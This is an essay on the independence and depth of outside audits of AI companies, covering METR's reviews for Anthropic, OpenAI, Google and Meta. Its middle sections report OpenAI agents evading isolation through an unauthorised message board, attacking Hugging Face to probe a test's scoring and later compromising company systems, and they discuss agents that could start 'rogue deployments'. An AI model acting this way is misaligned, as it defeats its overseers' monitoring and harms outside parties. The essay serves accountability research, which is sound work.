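In the notation used earlier, the first five questions mostly concern *p*, the chance that outsiders discover a broken promise, and the last concerns *c*, what the company loses if they do. Conflicts of interest can weaken an audit even when all six answers look good. Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one very bad answer can cancel several good ones. For example, giving an auditor deep access is of little use to the public if the company can suppress the findings.

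### Anthropic's August risk report

METR's staff reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, and they worked on very different terms.

One section of Anthropic's Risk Report concerned misalignment, the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and after hearing its comments the reviewers made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

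Anthropic's restraint does not make up for the narrow access. If the company had left an embarrassing incident out of its report, the reviewers would probably not have known. Their review is therefore a reasonable check on Anthropic's reasoning but a very poor one on whether its evidence was complete. Jurkovic and colleagues themselves called it relatively lightweight. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new policy on evaluators.

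The other part concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, and the small difference in wording was important. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

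The company's early-warning threshold seems to have been a speed-up of two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a gap of 1.5 per cent is well within the uncertainty of any such estimate. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, but readers would have concluded from it that the company had not crossed the threshold, when the private version suggested that it might have.

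Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and it evidently left this comparison in. That counts strongly in its favour on the fourth question, because a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would probably have removed the quotation that made its public report look worse. Anthropic was less open about METR's assessment of its research pace, published the same day. It removed most of the strongest evidence from that assessment.

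Anthropic still had much control over the standard. It had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so it both set the threshold and made the first judgement about whether it had crossed it. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule, but outsiders should check whether the old rule would have led to the same conclusion. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This review might catch errors, but it is not an outside check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

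The review was also slow. METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July and published its view on 5 November, 113 days later. Gomez and colleagues cite about the same interval between major model releases. A warning published after the next model is released can improve the next report, but it cannot affect decisions about the models it describes.

### How METR's criticism of Anthropic changed things

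An earlier review helps to show whether Anthropic responds to criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been misleading, though true, because it would have left out the criticism of the evidence.

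Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also reviewed a set of expected corrections to the report and still found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

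METR had recommended that Anthropic use other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. By August, Anthropic's private report contained at least one such indicator, which METR used to derive the figure of 1.97. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, although Anthropic had its own reasons to want better measurements.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's second review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's review prompted the announcement. But the sequence from February to November looks more like accountability than a single critical report would, because METR made specific complaints and some of what it complained about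 later changed. The main weakness is that nobody could have compelled Anthropic to make those changes.

### Four companies in one report

Before METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May 2026, it sent each company a private report about that company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

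METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but it expected this to become easier within months. The four companies helped METR reach a conclusion that was uncomfortable for them, so the report does well on the fourth question.

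It does badly on the third. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, even after reading METR's private criticism, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. The four named companies all stayed, so this option mainly affects what readers can infer about the others. A company missing from the report might never have been invited, might have declined, or might have left after being criticized.

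Companies' option to leave may also have made METR gentler with those that stayed. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the project's design and its own judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting such claims was probably right, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back may be too quick to judge that a claim is weak and irrelevant.

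METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is probably the biggest limitation for accountability. Suppose three companies monitor their agents well and the fourth does it badly. Customers who read only that the industry has weaknesses don't know to take their business away from the fourth company, and its engineers don't know they would be safer working elsewhere. The public learns something important, but *c* stays close to zero for the company most at fault. METR may have had to accept this to get four competitors to take part.

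METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", so companies that cite their participation as proof of accountability would be claiming more than METR does. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could easily prevent companies from withdrawing unnoticed by announcing the participants at the start and reporting any withdrawal.

### Six days at OpenAI

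The Hugging Face investigation was narrow but surprisingly thorough within its limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to understand how OpenAI's test scored them than to steal its answers.

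OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. That question is sensible, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

The exclusions matter more. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI itself had said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards and went on to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both matters were outside the investigation's scope.

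The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or had since fixed the problem, so their report would have read much the same whether the company's safeguards had been careful or careless. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it provides almost no basis for reassuring people about OpenAI's management.

The Decoder describes what METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident needs, which is a useful standard for judging the access:

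| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
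| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since training was outside the scope |

OpenAI deserves credit for improving METR's access during the work. It originally planned a two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided about a thousand more transcripts. A company that wanted only a quick endorsement would probably have accepted the first draft.

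METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it transcripts for all the relevant agents. It picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had withheld the agents responsible for a quarter of the messages, METR would have failed to find an author for about 25 of the 100. METR concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, so the check could have missed activity that appeared in neither the copy nor the transcripts. It is still a good example of how an auditor can test whether a company's evidence is complete.

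The analysis is harder to trust. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave them to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found errors in this work and expects that others remain. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents that had used the message board during the incident. It would have been better to have a different company's model repeat part of the analysis, but as far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI has done so.

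OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR had included more than 100 in its private report to the company, so it paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. It says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers know less about the changes METR made to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. METR knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

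### OpenAI's November agreements and Altman's pledge

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's. OpenAI says its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give assessors some of the same internal resources as its researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". These may include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

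An employee who finds something odd in a training record can usually look for the explanation in another team's files. Even with this much access, an assessor admitted for one agreed purpose has to ask the company, which then learns what the assessor suspects. METR can also choose its own priorities only within the large training run it will assess first, so a worse problem in a smaller run would be outside the assessment.

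Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in some respects than those of the *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and will list questions it could not assess. It will be hard to tell whether a redaction was meant to protect confidential information or to hide an unfavourable finding, since such a finding will often rest on confidential evidence.

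The terms on conversations with employees are more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account when the engineer is the only source. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. One refusal among fifty confirmations would be worth asking about, but if a company refused everything, its refusals would reveal little about any particular claim.

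Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of models' internals to make training safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well do more for safety than a critical report would, but an outsider should not count it as a fourth independent audit.

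According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim about the Accord plausible. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by widening access after these pilots. Outsiders should judge the company against what Altman promised in September, because a company that can replace a demanding promise with an easier one can appear to have kept its word when it has not.

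### The four cases compared

The August column in the table refers to METR's review of the section on automated research, which had much deeper access than the review of misalignment.

| Question | Anthropic's August risk report | *Frontier Risk Report* | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Anthropic wrote the claims; METR chose how to examine them | METR, with the companies' agreement | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the seven questions | Both sides, with some freedom for assessors inside it |
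| What access did they get? | Private report, internal data and staff | Internal models, chains of thought and private information | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who could edit? | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently | OpenAI could redact; METR could describe the terms | OpenAI can redact Apollo's reports, but not just for being unfavourable |
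| Have bad findings appeared? | Yes, about a named company | Yes, but with few comparisons between companies | Yes, about the agents more than the company | None yet |
| Did anyone recheck? | METR checked Anthropic; nobody outside has fully checked METR | Not yet; METR may repeat the exercise | METR tested the data; no second outside team | Too early |
| What did the company have to do? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No known duty to act on findings |

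In each of the three completed cases, METR published something that the companies would probably have preferred to keep quiet, so none was crude audit-washing. The August review comes closest to an informative audit, because METR tested a specific claim by a named company, had private evidence that could contradict it, and published a disagreement.

The other cases are more mixed. The *Frontier Risk Report* has the widest coverage but is weakest at assigning responsibility. The Hugging Face investigation covers the agents in excellent detail but includes very little about their managers. OpenAI's new agreements could turn out better than either, particularly if Apollo publishes a finding that OpenAI dislikes. Their terms are good, which is a reason to expect good reports but does not guarantee them.

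If an auditor exposes a broken promise and no customer, employee, investor or regulator reacts, the company keeps whatever it gained by breaking it, and its rivals learn that they can safely do the same. A critical report that leads to no change is therefore weak accountability, even if the auditor was honest. The company may even benefit by citing the criticism as proof of its openness.

Criticism can be useful even without a formal penalty. Lawmakers may act on it later, and engineers may use it to win an argument with their managers. Some recommendations are wrong, so a company that rejects one and explains why may be behaving more responsibly than a company that accepts every recommendation without acting on any.

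To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs a dated response to each finding and a later check by someone other than the company. For example, an auditor might make 20 recommendations, of which the company accepts 18 and reports six months later that it has carried out 12. It then lets the auditor back in, and the auditor confirms that four have been carried out. The company would probably mention the 18 in its press release, but an outsider should rely on the four until someone has checked the rest.
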